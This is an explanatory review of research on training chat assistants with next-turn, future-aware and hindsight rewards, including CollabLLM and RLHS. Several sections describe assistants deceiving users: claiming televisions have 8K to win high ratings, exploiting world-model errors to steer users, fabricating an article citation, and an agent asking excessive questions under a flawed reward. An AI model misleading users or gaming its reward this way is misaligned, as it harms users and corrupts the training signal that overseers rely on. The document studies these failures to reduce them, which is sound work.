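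The differences were small. In Wu and colleagues' plot, the six models range from 36.5 to 37.3 for BLEU, from 1,840 to 2,190 for tokens and from 54 to 70 for interactivity. Looking ahead therefore added at most 0.8 BLEU points. Even the lowest BLEU score is 1.5 points above the prompted model's 35.0 in the main tests, which suggests that training on a next-turn reward already achieves most of the improvement in documents. This is tentative because all six models were less interactive than the PPO and DPO models in the main tests, so the training may have differed.

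The benefit may also be hard to detect in work on documents, because BLEU has weaknesses and the chosen and rejected replies differed little in MR. A wrong guess about what a program should do has clearer consequences, but Wu and colleagues did not repeat the comparison for code or mathematics.

For code, the paper gives only one example, the tokenizing request, which shows how a next-turn judge can go wrong but not how often. The helpfulness judge that rated the wrong guess higher had a description of the user's intent in its prompt. But it was told to assess whether the reply gave enough information to solve the problem, and a clarifying question gives none. The clarifying reply that MR scored higher was also imperfect. Along with more useful questions about the tokenizer and error handling, it asked which version of NLTK the user had, which the simulated user didn't know.

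Earlier, more closely controlled experiments also found little effect. REFUEL produced a small gain, and Shani and colleagues found none when they had replies judged after simulated continuations.

### Does the assistant learn when to ask?

Asking more questions helps only if the assistant asks them at the right time. Wu and colleagues took the online DPO model they had trained on coding and tested it, without further training, on Abg-CoQA, a set of questions about short stories. The assistant should ask for clarification when a question is ambiguous and answer when it is clear. In one story, a child visits the zoo with his grandparents and then goes home, and the question is "Where did they go when they left?", which could refer to leaving the zoo or to the grandparents leaving the child.

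| Model | Asks when the question is ambiguous | Answers when the question is clear |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15.4% | 95.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.3% | 90.4% |
| CollabLLM | 52.8% | 72.3% |

CollabLLM took the correct action on ambiguous questions more than three times as often as the model it started from. But it also asked for clarification on 28% of clear questions, up from 10%. The gap between how often it asked about ambiguous questions and how often it asked about clear ones grew from 7 to 25 percentage points, so it was not simply asking more at random.

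Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on how many questions are ambiguous. Suppose that a needless question is as bad as a missing one, and that a share p of all questions is ambiguous. CollabLLM then gains 36.6 points on that share and loses 18.1 on the rest, and it breaks even when

36.6 × p = 18.1 × (1 − p), so p ≈ 0.33

If fewer than a third of questions are ambiguous, the untrained model takes the correct action more often. Wu and colleagues emphasize the average of the two accuracies, which weights clear and ambiguous questions equally. On that average, CollabLLM is well ahead of GPT-4o, 62.6% to 55.5%. On macro F1, another summary of the same choices, GPT-4o is slightly ahead, 56.6 to 55.1. Neither measure shows whether CollabLLM's questions addressed the actual ambiguity.

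Real requests may well be above the break-even point. *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (Zhang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 5,000 queries to a commercial assistant and found that over half lacked critical information. Models asked for it in fewer than 11% of those cases, and larger models were no better. Some missing details don't justify a question, though, because the assistant can state a reasonable assumption and let the user correct it.

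Their method, DialogGRPO, combines a next-turn reward with a future-aware one. They started with complete queries and removed details, so they knew exactly what was missing from each vague version. A language model that knew the missing details then proposed several questions at each point in the conversation, and a simulated user revealed a detail only when a question matched it. Different sequences of questions that uncovered the same details led to the same point, which kept the number of possible conversations manageable. A question earned

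reward = details revealed at once + average final score of the conversations that can follow

The final score was based on how well the answer covered the user's needs, minus a penalty for each question. A question that revealed nothing scored below the average for that point in the conversation. Because the team had mapped all these conversations in advance, training needed no further simulation.

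With this training, Qwen3.5-27B drew out missing information on over 88% of vague queries without asking too much about complete ones. The setup favored asking questions because the simulated users always answered when a question matched a missing detail. Real users may not know the answer or may not want to give it.

### The study with 201 people

Wu and colleagues recruited 201 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each participant wrote a blog post, a personal statement or a piece of creative writing with one of three anonymous assistants: the plain model, the prompted model or CollabLLM. Participants first chose a topic and wrote down rough ideas that the assistant could not see, and were instructed to share them gradually. They exchanged at least eight messages with the assistant and rated the interaction every three turns. At the end, they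 rated the document and the whole interaction on a scale from 1 to 10.

Wu and colleagues report in their abstract that CollabLLM increased user satisfaction by 17.6%. This number matches the percentage-point difference between the share of participants who rated their document 9 or 10 with CollabLLM (56.9%) and with the plain model (39.3%). It is therefore not a 17.6% rise in average satisfaction. In a blog post, they report that CollabLLM's average ratings differed from the best baseline's by 0.12 points for the document and 0.14 for the interaction.

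The published percentages fit 33 of 58 people giving top marks to CollabLLM and 24 of 61 giving them to the plain model. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large slightly more than one time in twenty. The evidence on engagement is somewhat stronger. About 64% of participants found CollabLLM highly engaging, compared with 43% for the plain model.

Participants also finished 10.4% sooner with CollabLLM than with the plain model, saving about two minutes, and 15.6% sooner than with the prompted model, which often asked unnecessary questions. Ratings collected during the conversation fell between the sixth and ninth turns for the plain model but rose for the other two assistants. CollabLLM's ratings were consistently higher than the prompted model's.

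Participants' comments fit these results. Wu and colleagues report that one person using CollabLLM expected a quick summary and was surprised to get questions, but felt that the result needed less editing. Others complained that it asked them to repeat information they had already given and that it didn't know about a recent sporting event. A user of the prompted model complained about getting the same questions "over and over".

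The study has no group whose assistant had equivalent training with a next-turn reward. The blog post's description of the plain model as a baseline "trained with single-turn rewards" can refer only to the general training that Meta gave Llama before release. CollabLLM had additional training on conversations about writing in which GPT-4o, a much stronger model, wrote the assistant's replies. People may have preferred CollabLLM because it had learned from GPT-4o or had practiced the task, even if looking ahead contributed nothing. The comparison with the prompted model rules out only the possibility that a good prompt would have done as well.

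### Rewarding more than success

Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents*, applied the idea to agents, which are models that carry out a task with tools such as code search. They rewrote precise reports of software problems to make them vague, then trained an agent to find the functions that needed changing. The agent could question a simulated user who knew the full report and had one of 20 preferences about how to interact, such as wanting no questions or wanting all of them at the start.

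The agent received a reward at the end of the interaction, which had three parts. The first was success at the task. The second penalized questions according to the effort they required of the user. There was no penalty for a question that the full report could answer, a penalty of 0.1 for one that the user could not answer, and a penalty of 0.5 for one that forced the user to inspect the code. The third rewarded the agent for respecting the user's preference. The table compares the untrained model, Seed-OSS-36B, with a version trained only on success and one trained on all three parts.

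| Training | Task success (F1) | Sessions with little user effort | Preference respected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.6 | 43.7% | 69.1% |
| Success only | 56.8 | 42.5% | 57.4% |
| All three parts | 56.3 | 75.6% | 89.3% |

The success-only reward also took later consequences into account, because the score came after the agent had finished. It raised success as much as the full reward did but made the agent less respectful of users' preferences and no easier to work with. Looking ahead therefore improves only the aspects of the conversation that the final score measures. When Sun and colleagues removed only the user-effort part of the full reward, the agent came to rely on the user and asked more and more questions that were hard or impossible to answer.

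With the full reward, the agent asked a question on 100% of vague reports, up from 50%, and still rarely asked when the report was precise. Part of the gain carried over to a study with 33 participants who had programming experience, where the trained agent's overall score was 3.75, against 3.45 for the untrained model and 3.79 for GPT-5. The trained agent solved 71% of the problems and the untrained model 70%, so Sun and colleagues attribute the higher score mainly to better interaction.

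In 79% of cases, participants thought the number of questions was about right. Some still complained that the agent asked too many questions or generic ones, or that it went in circles when they couldn't supply a detail. The trained agent also asked people more high-effort questions than the untrained one did, although there had been very few such questions in simulation. Here too, the trained agent was compared with an untrained model rather than one trained on next-turn rewards.

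### CollabLLM's tasks and rewards on other models

In *Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B on CollabLLM's document and mathematics tasks, plus one in which the assistant questions a patient and makes a diagnosis. They rewarded complete simulated conversations for task success, with a very small penalty for length. The reward included no rating for interactivity, so any gain in task success cannot come from a judge that scores questions highly.

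Their main question was how to divide the credit for a conversation among its turns. In their best method, a second model learns to predict from the text whether a conversation will succeed. It gives each turn k a score s_k, and the turn's reward is its share of the final result R:

reward for turn k = R × e^(s_k/η) / (sum of e^(s_j/η) over all turns j)

The number η controls how unequally credit is divided among the turns. With η = 1, three turns with scores of 2, 1 and 0 receive 67%, 24% and 9% of the credit. The table shows the results for one of the training algorithms tested.

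| Credit for each turn | Maths: correct | Documents: BLEU | Diagnosis score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 25.8 | 25.0 | 25.5 |
| The full result for every turn | 29.1 | 37.4 | 65.1 |
| Shares set by an LLM judge | 28.9 | 42.3 | 66.8 |
| Shares set by the learned model | 32.5 | 44.8 | 69.2 |

Training on simulated conversations helped on all three tasks, most of all in diagnosis, where the assistant has to find out the symptoms before it can succeed. Using the learned model to divide credit among turns helped further. Wang and colleagues reported a further gain of 34.4% for mathematics, but that figure includes the length penalty, and accuracy alone rose by 3.4 percentage points. When three human experts picked the best and worst turns in 32 conversations, the learned model agreed with 48 of their 64 choices, compared with 16 expected by chance. All the trained assistants learned from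 how conversations ended, so the experiment compared kinds of future-aware reward and did not test next-turn rewards.

A closer replication of CollabLLM's reward gave mixed results. In *CollabSciReM*, Gaddipati, Rabby and Auer (2026) trained four Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on simulated conversations about research methods. One version used a reward modeled on CollabLLM's, with terms for accuracy, interactivity and length. Its replies were much shorter than those of the untrained models, but its main score rose in only 9 of 20 cases (four models on five science and mathematics tests). Several of the gains were on multiple-choice tests where the untrained model had scored no better than guessing. Gaddipati and colleagues suspect that one of these gains came partly from the model learning to state its answer in the right format.

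The other version added terms for justification, logical flow and novelty, among others. For all four models, an LLM judge from a different model family preferred its conversations to those of the CollabLLM-style version. With Llama-3.1-8B, where both versions wrote replies of equal length, the version with the added terms won 65.3% of comparisons. As with the software agents, changing what the reward measured made a clear difference with the same conversations and training method.

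### Truthfulness and sycophancy

Wu and colleagues did not measure whether CollabLLM tells users the truth or just what they want to hear. For code and mathematics, the reward checks the final answer but not the statements before it. For documents, it only compares the wording with that of a published article. The judge is told not to let correctness affect the interactivity rating, so an assistant can get full marks for interactivity while saying false things. Participants in the human study wrote personal statements, stories and blog posts and rated their own documents, so false statements might easily have gone unnoticed.

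CollabLLM often asks questions, which could make it less sycophantic. One participant complained that the plain model "just agreed with me on pretty much everything". But asking users what they prefer is different from telling them that a belief is wrong, and none of CollabLLM's tasks required the assistant to contradict anyone.

The study by Gaddipati and colleagues comes closest to testing truthfulness. They asked 25 people with graduate degrees to talk about research with three versions of Llama-3.1-8B and report whether the answers contained hallucinations, meaning invented or false information. Participants rated 40% of the untrained model's responses as free of hallucinations, compared with 44% for a version trained on accuracy and interactivity and 52% for the version trained with the scientific reward. If each person gave one verdict per model, these figures correspond to 10, 11 and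 13 people, so the version trained on accuracy and interactivity differed from the untrained model by one person.

In one simulated conversation, a researcher asks for studies of two techniques used in PET/MR imaging, a type of medical scan. The assistant, trained on the CollabLLM-style reward, recommends an article in the journal *Radiology* and cites exact settings from it. In the next turn, it gives the volume and year but leaves a placeholder for the article's identification number. A simulated researcher who cannot look up the article has little reason to object, so the conversation can continue as if the article existed.

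## How does rating in hindsight work, and why should it discourage misleading answers?

RLHS delays the rating until the simulated user has acted on the advice and seen the result, so that the rating can reflect false statements that went unchallenged during the conversation. Liang and colleagues argue that this removes much of what an assistant can gain by misleading people.

### Why an immediate rating can reward a false claim

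In one example, a customer wants a television with 8K resolution. An online shop offers three sets, and none has it. The shop's assistant can read the specifications, but the customer can't. An assistant trained on immediate ratings tells the customer that two of the sets have 8K, while one trained on hindsight ratings says that none does.

The customer who hears the false claim leaves the conversation happy. A good rating at that moment reflects the television the assistant has led the customer to expect. Liang and colleagues see this as a case of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being reliable once people try to optimize it. If training rewards users' optimistic forecasts, the assistant learns to make users optimistic, whether or not they have reason to be.

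To make the argument precise, they define the user's utility as the sum of the rewards that follow the conversation. Counting steps from the end of the conversation, it is

U = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … + γ^N r_N

Here r is how well things go for the user at each step, judged by the user's own preferences. The discount γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less, and N is how many steps ahead the sum runs. Nobody knows U when the conversation ends, so a rating has to rely on some estimate of it. Liang and colleagues compare two estimates:

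foresight value = Σ_s b(s | z) × EU(s, z)

hindsight value = Σ_s P_W(s) × EU(s, z)

The letter s stands for the relevant facts, such as whether a television has 8K, and z stands for the user's state of mind after the conversation. EU(s, z) is the expected utility if the facts are s and the user acts on z. The probability of those facts is b(s | z) in the foresight value, which the user assigns, and P_W(s) in the hindsight value, which the world model assigns.

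The user's state of mind, z, affects the foresight value by determining both what the user does and how good the user thinks the result will be. It affects the hindsight value only by determining what the user does. The world model doesn't take the conversation as input, so a false claim can't raise the value it assigns to a purchase.

Liang and colleagues score purchases with a measure called true utility. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying a product without the required feature scores −1. A suitable product scores the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid, so the best possible choice scores 1. If the customer is 90% sure of the false claim and buys the cheaper set, the customer expects a score of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8.

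| Answer | Customer's decision | Foresight value | Hindsight value |
|---|---|---|---|
| "None of them has 8K" (true) | Buys nothing | 0 | 0 |
| "Two of them have 8K" (false) | Buys the cheaper one | 0.8 | −1 |

A rating based on the foresight value favours the false answer, and one based on the hindsight value favours the true one.

In practice, the judge reads the conversation as well as the outcome, so its rating only approximates the hindsight value, and a charming answer can still earn extra credit. But the judge can check the answer against the outcome. Liang and colleagues use a satisfaction scale whose lowest mark is for misleading or incorrect information, and a customer can't apply that criterion without knowing what the television can do.

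### From a conversation to a training pair

Testing on real customers would be slow, and unfair to those who bought the wrong product, so Liang and colleagues simulate the whole episode. Llama-3.1-70B plays the customer, the judge and the world model, and Llama models with 7 or 8 billion parameters play the assistant. A program picks a type of product and generates three options, each with a price and eight features. An option's description can confirm each feature, rule it out or leave it open, so there are 3⁸ = 6,561 possible combinations per description. The assistant sees all of this, and the customer sees at most the prices. The customer requires one particular feature and, in some episodes, also wants the lowest price.

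The customer asks the assistant about the options, thinks the conversation over, and then buys one or leaves. The world model simulates what happens next, such as the customer discovering whether the new television has 8K. The judge compares the service at two shops, knowing how each visit turned out, and picks the more satisfactory one. That choice becomes a preference pair, which is used to train the assistant with DPO or to train a reward model for PPO. For comparison, Liang and colleagues train other assistants on choices the judge makes before learning the outcomes. They also built similar tasks for recommending restaurants and online courses. Each task has 10,000 training pairs.

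The simulation is needed only during training. The finished assistant answers customers without predicting what they will do or how they will later feel about the answer.

The judge's preference covers a whole conversation, so the training algorithm has to divide the credit among the replies. This is easy in the shopping task, where the assistant gives only a greeting and one substantive answer in each published conversation.

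Liang and colleagues also compared the simulated customer with people. In ten scenarios with 30 participants each, the model preferred the same shop as the majority every time, and its purchases matched people's in 95% of cases. Ten scenarios are few, since a model that agreed with the majority only three-quarters of the time would still match all ten about once in 18 attempts. They also don't mention outcomes when describing this check, so it supports the simulation of customers' decisions more than that of their reactions when they learn the truth.

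### How much the judge learns

Liang and colleagues use two versions of hindsight. With *partial hindsight*, the judge gets limited information, much like a real customer who learns about the product they bought. With *oracle hindsight*, the judge gets full information, including facts about the products the customer didn't buy.

A failed dishwasher recommendation illustrates the difference. The customer wants adjustable racks. Options A ($950) and B ($770) have them, and the description of option C ($584) doesn't mention them. The assistant trained on immediate ratings claims that A and C have adjustable racks, and the customer buys C. The assistant trained with partial hindsight says that A is the only option that meets the requirement, and the customer buys A.

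The second customer gets a suitable dishwasher but pays $180 too much, for a true utility of 770/950, or about 0.81. A judge with partial hindsight learns that the racks are adjustable and has no reason to complain, while a judge with oracle hindsight would also learn about option B. Liang and colleagues describe the answer as withholding information, but its claim that only A qualifies is also false. Partial hindsight therefore discourages false claims about what the customer buys more than false claims about the alternatives.

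Partial hindsight is closer to what real feedback could provide, because shoppers rarely test the dishwashers they decided against. A developer with the complete product data can easily give a simulated judge oracle hindsight, but nobody has equivalent data for advice about careers or medical treatment.

### How far ahead does the judge need to see?

A missing feature comes to light almost immediately, but other consequences take longer. Liang and colleagues prove a result about a judge who sees only the first N steps after the conversation. When such a judge compares two courses of action, the estimated difference in utility can be wrong by at most

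γ^(N+1) × (highest reward − lowest reward) / (1 − γ)

This is the most that the unseen later rewards could add or take away. If rewards lie between −1 and 1 and γ is 0.9, the limit is 18 for N = 0, about 6.3 for N = 10 and about 0.09 for N = 50. Under these assumptions, two courses of action can differ in total utility by at most 20.

Their theorem turns this limit into a statement about preferences. It assumes a judge who picks the better of two outcomes more reliably the further apart they are, following the same S-shaped function σ that converts reward differences into probabilities in RLHF. If D is the difference the judge has observed and B is the limit above, the probability of preferring the first outcome lies between

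σ(β(D − B)) and σ(β(D + B))

where β measures how consistently the judge picks the better outcome. Take β = 1 and D = 1. A judge who saw everything would have D as the complete difference and would prefer the first outcome 73% of the time. With 10 steps of hindsight, the theorem guarantees only that the probability lies between about 0.5% and 99.9%, which is hardly a guarantee at all. With 50 steps, it lies between 71% and 75%.

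These are worst cases. If the customer discovers the missing 8K in the first step and nothing later depends on it, one step is enough. The theorem is more informative about advice with slow effects, such as which course to study, where it requires a long simulation. It also doesn't specify how long a step is. Fifty steps could be fifty days or fifty years, and a simulation of fifty years would involve a lot of guesswork.

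The theorem concerns rewards that the judge hasn't seen yet and doesn't mention misleading answers. Liang and colleagues treat ordinary RLHF as the case N = 0, in which the judge ignores everything after the conversation. The television customer, however, does predict what will happen later, and gets it wrong because of what the assistant said. The reason to expect less deception is therefore that the world model is independent of the answer, and the theorem doesn't address that independence.

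The theorem also assumes that the judge sees what really happens and interprets it correctly. A judge who blames the shop's assistant for a late delivery, or who doesn't notice that the picture is below 8K, will give misleading ratings no matter how far ahead the simulation runs.

### Errors in the world model

In the abstract of the July 2026 version, Liang and colleagues write that their result holds even if the AI's own world model simulates the outcomes. They reason that the world model may be wrong, but its mistakes don't depend on what the assistant tells the user, so the assistant has no incentive to distort the simulated outcomes.

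The assistant's claims can't mislead the world model, but the assistant can exploit errors the model already makes. Suppose that a television lacks 8K, but the world model assigns a 60% probability to its having it. If the assistant falsely claims that the television has 8K, and the customer believes this and buys it, the claim scores an average of 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−1) = 0.2 in the simulation. The honest answer scores 0 because the customer buys nothing, so training would again favour the false claim. More generally, an assistant can learn which decisions the world model overrates and steer users toward them.

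The world model must therefore have information that the user lacks. *Future-as-Label* (2026), a paper on training models to predict events, points out that an LLM judge usually re-examines the same information the predictor had, so its biases carry over into the reward. A reward based on what later happened contains new evidence. Simulated hindsight falls between the two. In the shopping task, the simulation can use the product's real specifications, but if a user asks whether to accept a job in another city, the simulated outcome reflects only the world model's existing assumptions about such moves.

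Even then, keeping the conversation from the world model has some value, because claims it never receives can't mislead it. But this is possible only if the user's decision can be described without the assistant's words. In the shop there are four possible decisions, and the world model needs only the one the customer chose. When the assistant writes code, the decision is to run that code, and a world model can't predict the result without reading it. Code that looks correct but isn't could then mislead the world model in the same way it misleads the user. Running the code avoids this problem, but there is no equivalent test for a legal letter or a diet plan.

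### Harms that never come to light

A hindsight rating can penalize a misleading answer only if the rater finds out that it was misleading. In Liang and colleagues' study with human participants, those who bought a product learned whether it met their requirements. Those who bought nothing received no further information, so their hindsight ratings were based on the same knowledge as their immediate ones.

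Suppose the assistant says that no television in the shop has 8K when one of them does. The customer leaves and never learns of the mistake. A judge with partial hindsight can't tell this false answer from an honest "no" in a shop that has nothing suitable, and both visits have a true utility of 0. Comparing two shops helps somewhat, because if the other shop's assistant sells the customer a suitable set from the same range, the judge will probably prefer that shop. But if both assistants wrongly turn the customer away, the judge still can't detect the error.

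Software testers face a version of this problem when they plant a fault in a program to find out whether their tests catch it. A test that checks only the program's output can't catch a fault that never affects the output. *trajectory-judge* (2026) applies this idea to LLM judges of AI agents by labeling each fault by whether it affects the information the judge receives. Without such labels, a judge can appear to detect a type of fault that never affected the information it received.

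Harm can also stay hidden because the user lacks a comparison. For example, a person with a cold takes a useless remedy on the assistant's advice and recovers within a week, as they would have without it. Because the outcome is good, the person may credit the advice. Oracle hindsight could correct this, but only with a second simulation in which the person doesn't take the remedy.

### Good advice that turns out badly

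The television either has 8K or it doesn't, so chance plays little part in how the purchase turns out. The results of most advice depend more on chance. Suppose answer A leads to a good result 70% of the time and answer B 50% of the time, and a developer simulates one outcome for each. A ends well and B badly in 0.7 × 0.5 = 35% of pairs, and the reverse happens in 0.3 × 0.5 = 15%. In the other 50%, the outcomes are equally good or equally bad. The worse answer is therefore ranked first in 15/50 = 30% of the pairs with different outcomes.

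Training can tolerate much of this noise. If thousands of similar pairs favour A 70% of the time, the model will still learn to prefer A, though it will need more data. A more serious problem arises if knowing the outcome changes how the judge reads the answer.

Psychologists have studied this in people since the 1970s. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) asked 20 students to rate the quality of thinking behind medical decisions on a scale from −3 to 3. In one case, a man could have a heart operation that would relieve his pain and add five years to his life, but 8% of patients died from it. His physician decided to operate. The students rated this decision 0.85 on average when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died, even though the physician had known the same facts in both cases. Across all the matched cases, success raised the rating by 0.70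 points. Baron and Hershey called this effect *outcome bias*.

Baron and Hershey asked eight of the students whether outcomes ought to count, and seven said no, yet those seven showed the bias too. In another experiment, participants rated gambles that depended on a fair roulette wheel, so no hidden skill or knowledge could explain a win. On a scale from −30 to 30, they rated giving up a certain $200 for an 80% chance of $300 at 7.5 if the gambler won and −6.5 if the gambler lost.

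The original samples were small, but a larger study found the effect again. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated the heart operation case with 692 people, each of whom read about only one outcome. Ratings after success and failure differed by 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations, compared with 0.21 to 0.53 in the original. Among people who said outcomes shouldn't count, the difference was still 0.64.

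Outcome bias differs from *hindsight bias*, which Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated in 1975. In hindsight bias, people who know how something ended overestimate how likely that ending had seemed beforehand. Baron and Hershey stated the probabilities in their cases to rule out hindsight bias, and outcomes still affected the ratings. In everyday judgments, the two biases can add up.

Hindsight bias can lead a judge to penalize an assistant for stating risks accurately. Suppose the assistant tells a patient that an operation has an 8% risk of death. To a judge with this bias, 8% looks too low if the patient dies and needlessly gloomy if the patient survives. Survival is much more common, so the judge might often prefer an answer that didn't mention the risk. Hindsight ratings would then encourage a new kind of misleading answer.

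Baron and Hershey, however, consider it reasonable to judge a decision by its outcome when the decision maker knew things that the judge doesn't, because a bad outcome is then evidence about what that person knew. They add that this applies especially when decision makers have a motive to deceive their evaluators. This reasoning covers the television assistant, which has read the specifications and earns reward for pleasing the customer, but not an assistant that recommends an investment with no more information than the judge. Hindsight ratings are therefore better suited to exposing facts that the assistant concealed or misstated than to judging how well it handled uncertainty.

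Rating in hindsight can also fail to penalize an unfounded claim that happens to be true. In another example from Liang and colleagues, two televisions have 8K, and the description of a third, much cheaper one doesn't state its resolution. The assistant trained on immediate ratings claims that the third has 8K too. If it turns out to have 8K in the simulation, the customer gets a bargain and the judge has no reason to object, even though the assistant made the claim up.

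### Do language models judge by results too?

The judges in RLHS training are language models. Three studies from 2026 examined how knowing what came later affects such judges. All three used AI agents carrying out tasks, so the results may not apply to advice in conversation.

The cleanest test, in *What Process Evaluation of Coding Agents Actually Measures* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2026), varied only what the judge could see. The judge had to pick out the decisive step in records of coding agents searching for the files they needed to change. When it could also see what the agent did after the step under review, its choice moved later in 59 of 70 records and stayed the same in 10. The average shift was just over half the length of the record. The shift appeared in all three judge models tested.

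With the full record, the judge chose a step that opened or revealed one of the correct files 90% of the time, although only 41% of all steps did so. He and colleagues conclude that the judge picked steps that looked relevant to the result, which may not be the ones that caused it. They couldn't establish which steps did cause it. They estimated the effects of 190 steps by replaying the agent's work with a different action, but no effect remained statistically significant after they corrected for the number of tests. The experiment therefore shows that seeing later events changes the judge's verdict, but not which verdict was more accurate.

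Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Endpoint-Conditioned Process Value*, varied the judge's evidence in other ways. Their agents wrote software tests meant to detect a particular bug, and the judge, Qwen3-32B, rated the quality of the agents' work. Yan and colleagues then used information that neither the agents nor the judge had to measure the probability that a useful test got a higher rating than a useless one.

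That probability was 0.73 when the judge saw only the record of the work. It rose to 0.83 when the judge also learned the verdict on the finished test, which was whether it ran and failed on the faulty code, as it should. Showing the judge the correct fix for the bug, or hiding the output of the agent's tools, made no clear difference. But the informed judge's ratings added almost no information beyond the verdict and the cost of the work. Yan and colleagues conclude that the judge had largely repeated the verdict as a quality rating. This resembles outcome bias but isn't a strict case of it, because the verdict was relevant evidence about the work.

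Knowing the future can also make a judge better. In *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied an agent doing household tasks, such as heating a mug and putting it in a cabinet, in a text-based simulation. In one record, the agent put the mug away cold, took it out again, heated it and put it back. A judge called JEV, which returns scores instead of text, rated each action from 0 to 1. When JEV saw only the steps up to the action it was rating, it gave 0.79 to putting the cold mug away and 0.20 to opening the microwave. When it saw the whole record, the first score fell to 0.60 and the second rose to 0.76.

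The benefit depended on whether Liu and colleagues asked the judge if the task would succeed after an action or if the action had helped. When the judge can see the whole record, the first question has the same answer for every action, and JEV scored actions that achieved part of the goal only 0.05 higher than actions that did nothing. With the second question, the gap was 0.36. They then used JEV's scores and the final result to train a small Qwen model on the household tasks and a shopping simulation.

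| What the judge saw | What it answered | Household tasks completed | Shopping tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No judge, only the final result | – | 72.8% | 56.8% |
| Steps up to the action | Will the task succeed? | 79.0% | 67.7% |
| Steps up to the action | Did the action help? | 78.3% | 66.6% |
| The whole record | Will the task succeed? | 69.3% | 68.3% |
| The whole record | Did the action help? | 82.9% | 71.4% |

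On the household tasks, letting the judge see the whole record led to either the best or the worst training, depending on the question the judge was asked. The figures without a judge come from an earlier paper, so the comparison among the other four rows is more reliable. Chance matters less in these simulations than in real life. For example, putting a mug in a microwave and switching it on always heats it.

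In RLHS, Liang and colleagues ask which shop's service was more satisfactory, which invites the judge to report whether the purchase went well. The results suggest asking more specifically whether the assistant's statements were accurate in light of what the customer later found out. An honest assistant could then get a good rating even if its customer was unlucky, and so could one that correctly said it didn't know. Nobody has yet tested this wording in RLHS.

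### Averaging over many outcomes

The direct way to reduce the effect of luck is to simulate several outcomes for each answer and compare the averages, as MR does with its continuations. The hindsight value is itself an average, which Liang and colleagues say RLHS estimates by sampling outcomes repeatedly during training. But DPO ignores the size of the ratings, so it requires averaging them before ranking the answers.

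For the two answers that end well 70% and 50% of the time, more samples reduce the errors as follows.

| Simulated outcomes per answer | Untied pairs in the wrong order |
|---|---|
| 1 | 30% |
| 3 | 24% |
| 10 | 14% |
| 30 | about 4% |

Rare disasters make averaging more important. Suppose that one answer gains the user 1 point 90% of the time and loses them 20 points the other 10%, for an average of −1.1, while another answer always yields 0. If each answer is rated on a single outcome, the dangerous one scores higher in 90% of comparisons. Training DPO on more of these comparisons doesn't help, because it would learn the wrong preference more firmly. If each rating is averaged over 10 outcomes, the dangerous answer scores higher only if its sample contains no disaster, which happens 35% of the time. With 20 outcomes, this falls to 12%.

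Averaging over simulated outcomes could take little compute in RLHS, because the world model doesn't take the conversation as input. Once a developer has simulated many outcomes of buying option A, they can reuse them for every answer that leads a customer to buy it. The simulated customer in the shopping task chooses according to probabilities, which can be used to weight the average utility of each decision. If an answer leads to buying A with probability 0.6, C with 0.3 and nothing with 0.1, and the average utilities of these decisions are −1, 0.8 and 0, the answer scores −0.6 + 0.24 + 0 = −0.36. Two answers that lead to the same decisions with the same probabilities then get the same score, regardless of how any one customer's purchase turns out.

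A score calculated this way needs no judge, so it avoids outcome bias, but it requires a measure of utility like the one for televisions. When a judge has to rate each outcome, averaging the ratings evens out luck but doesn't remove the judge's consistent errors. Averaging also can't correct errors in the world model. If the model wrongly treats a television as having 8K, it will keep simulating a satisfied customer however many outcomes the developer samples.

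## How far does hindsight rating reduce misleading and sycophantic answers?

In the simulated shops built by Liang and colleagues, assistants trained on immediate ratings left customers worse off than if they had bought nothing, while assistants trained on hindsight ratings left them somewhat better off. An experiment with 200 people found a difference in the same direction. These results concern false claims about products. There is much less evidence on sycophancy, and it shows only a small change.

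### Results with simulated customers

Liang and colleagues tested their assistants on 1,200 new scenarios. They measured true utility, which runs from −1 for an unsuitable purchase to 1 for the best possible one. They also measured the simulated customers' satisfaction on a five-point scale, which they converted to the same range. The table covers Llama-2-7B as the shopping assistant. All the hindsight ratings in it come from judges with partial hindsight.

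| Training algorithm | Rating | Model that simulated the outcomes | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Immediate | – | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO | Hindsight | Llama-3.1-70B | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| PPO | Hindsight | Llama-2-7B | 0.49 | 0.12 |
| DPO | Immediate | – | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO | Hindsight | Llama-3.1-70B | 0.35 | 0.18 |

Only an unsuitable purchase scores below zero. An average of −0.71 therefore means that at least 71% of customers bought a product without the feature they needed, yet satisfaction averaged 4.9 out of 5. Satisfaction rose and true utility fell as training on immediate ratings continued. PPO lowered true utility more than DPO did, probably because DPO learns only from a fixed set of pairs. With hindsight ratings, the two algorithms reached the same true utility.

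A true utility of 0.18 still leaves a lot of room for improvement. If each option is equally likely to confirm the required feature, rule it out or leave it open, about 70% of customers can find an option that confirms it. An assistant that always led them to the cheapest such option would average a true utility of about 0.7. Satisfaction was also lower, at about 3.8 out of 5, perhaps because an honest assistant has to disappoint customers when no product meets their needs.

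In the third row, the world model was Llama-2-7B, the same small model as the assistant. True utility was 0.12, which differs from the result with the larger world model by 0.06, close to the reported uncertainty. A weak world model was therefore good enough here, but the shop is easy to simulate because the model only has to work out whether the product has the required feature, which the specifications often state. A small model could do much worse at simulating the results of career or medical advice.

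Liang and colleagues also didn't train an assistant with a judge that only checks facts, so their results don't show whether simulating the consequences has any benefit beyond checking the facts. A hindsight judge learns facts about the product that the customer didn't have. A developer could instead give the judge the product's specifications and ask whether the assistant's claims match them, without simulating a purchase. That judge would also catch the false claim about 8K resolution, and it could catch false claims about products the customer didn't buy.

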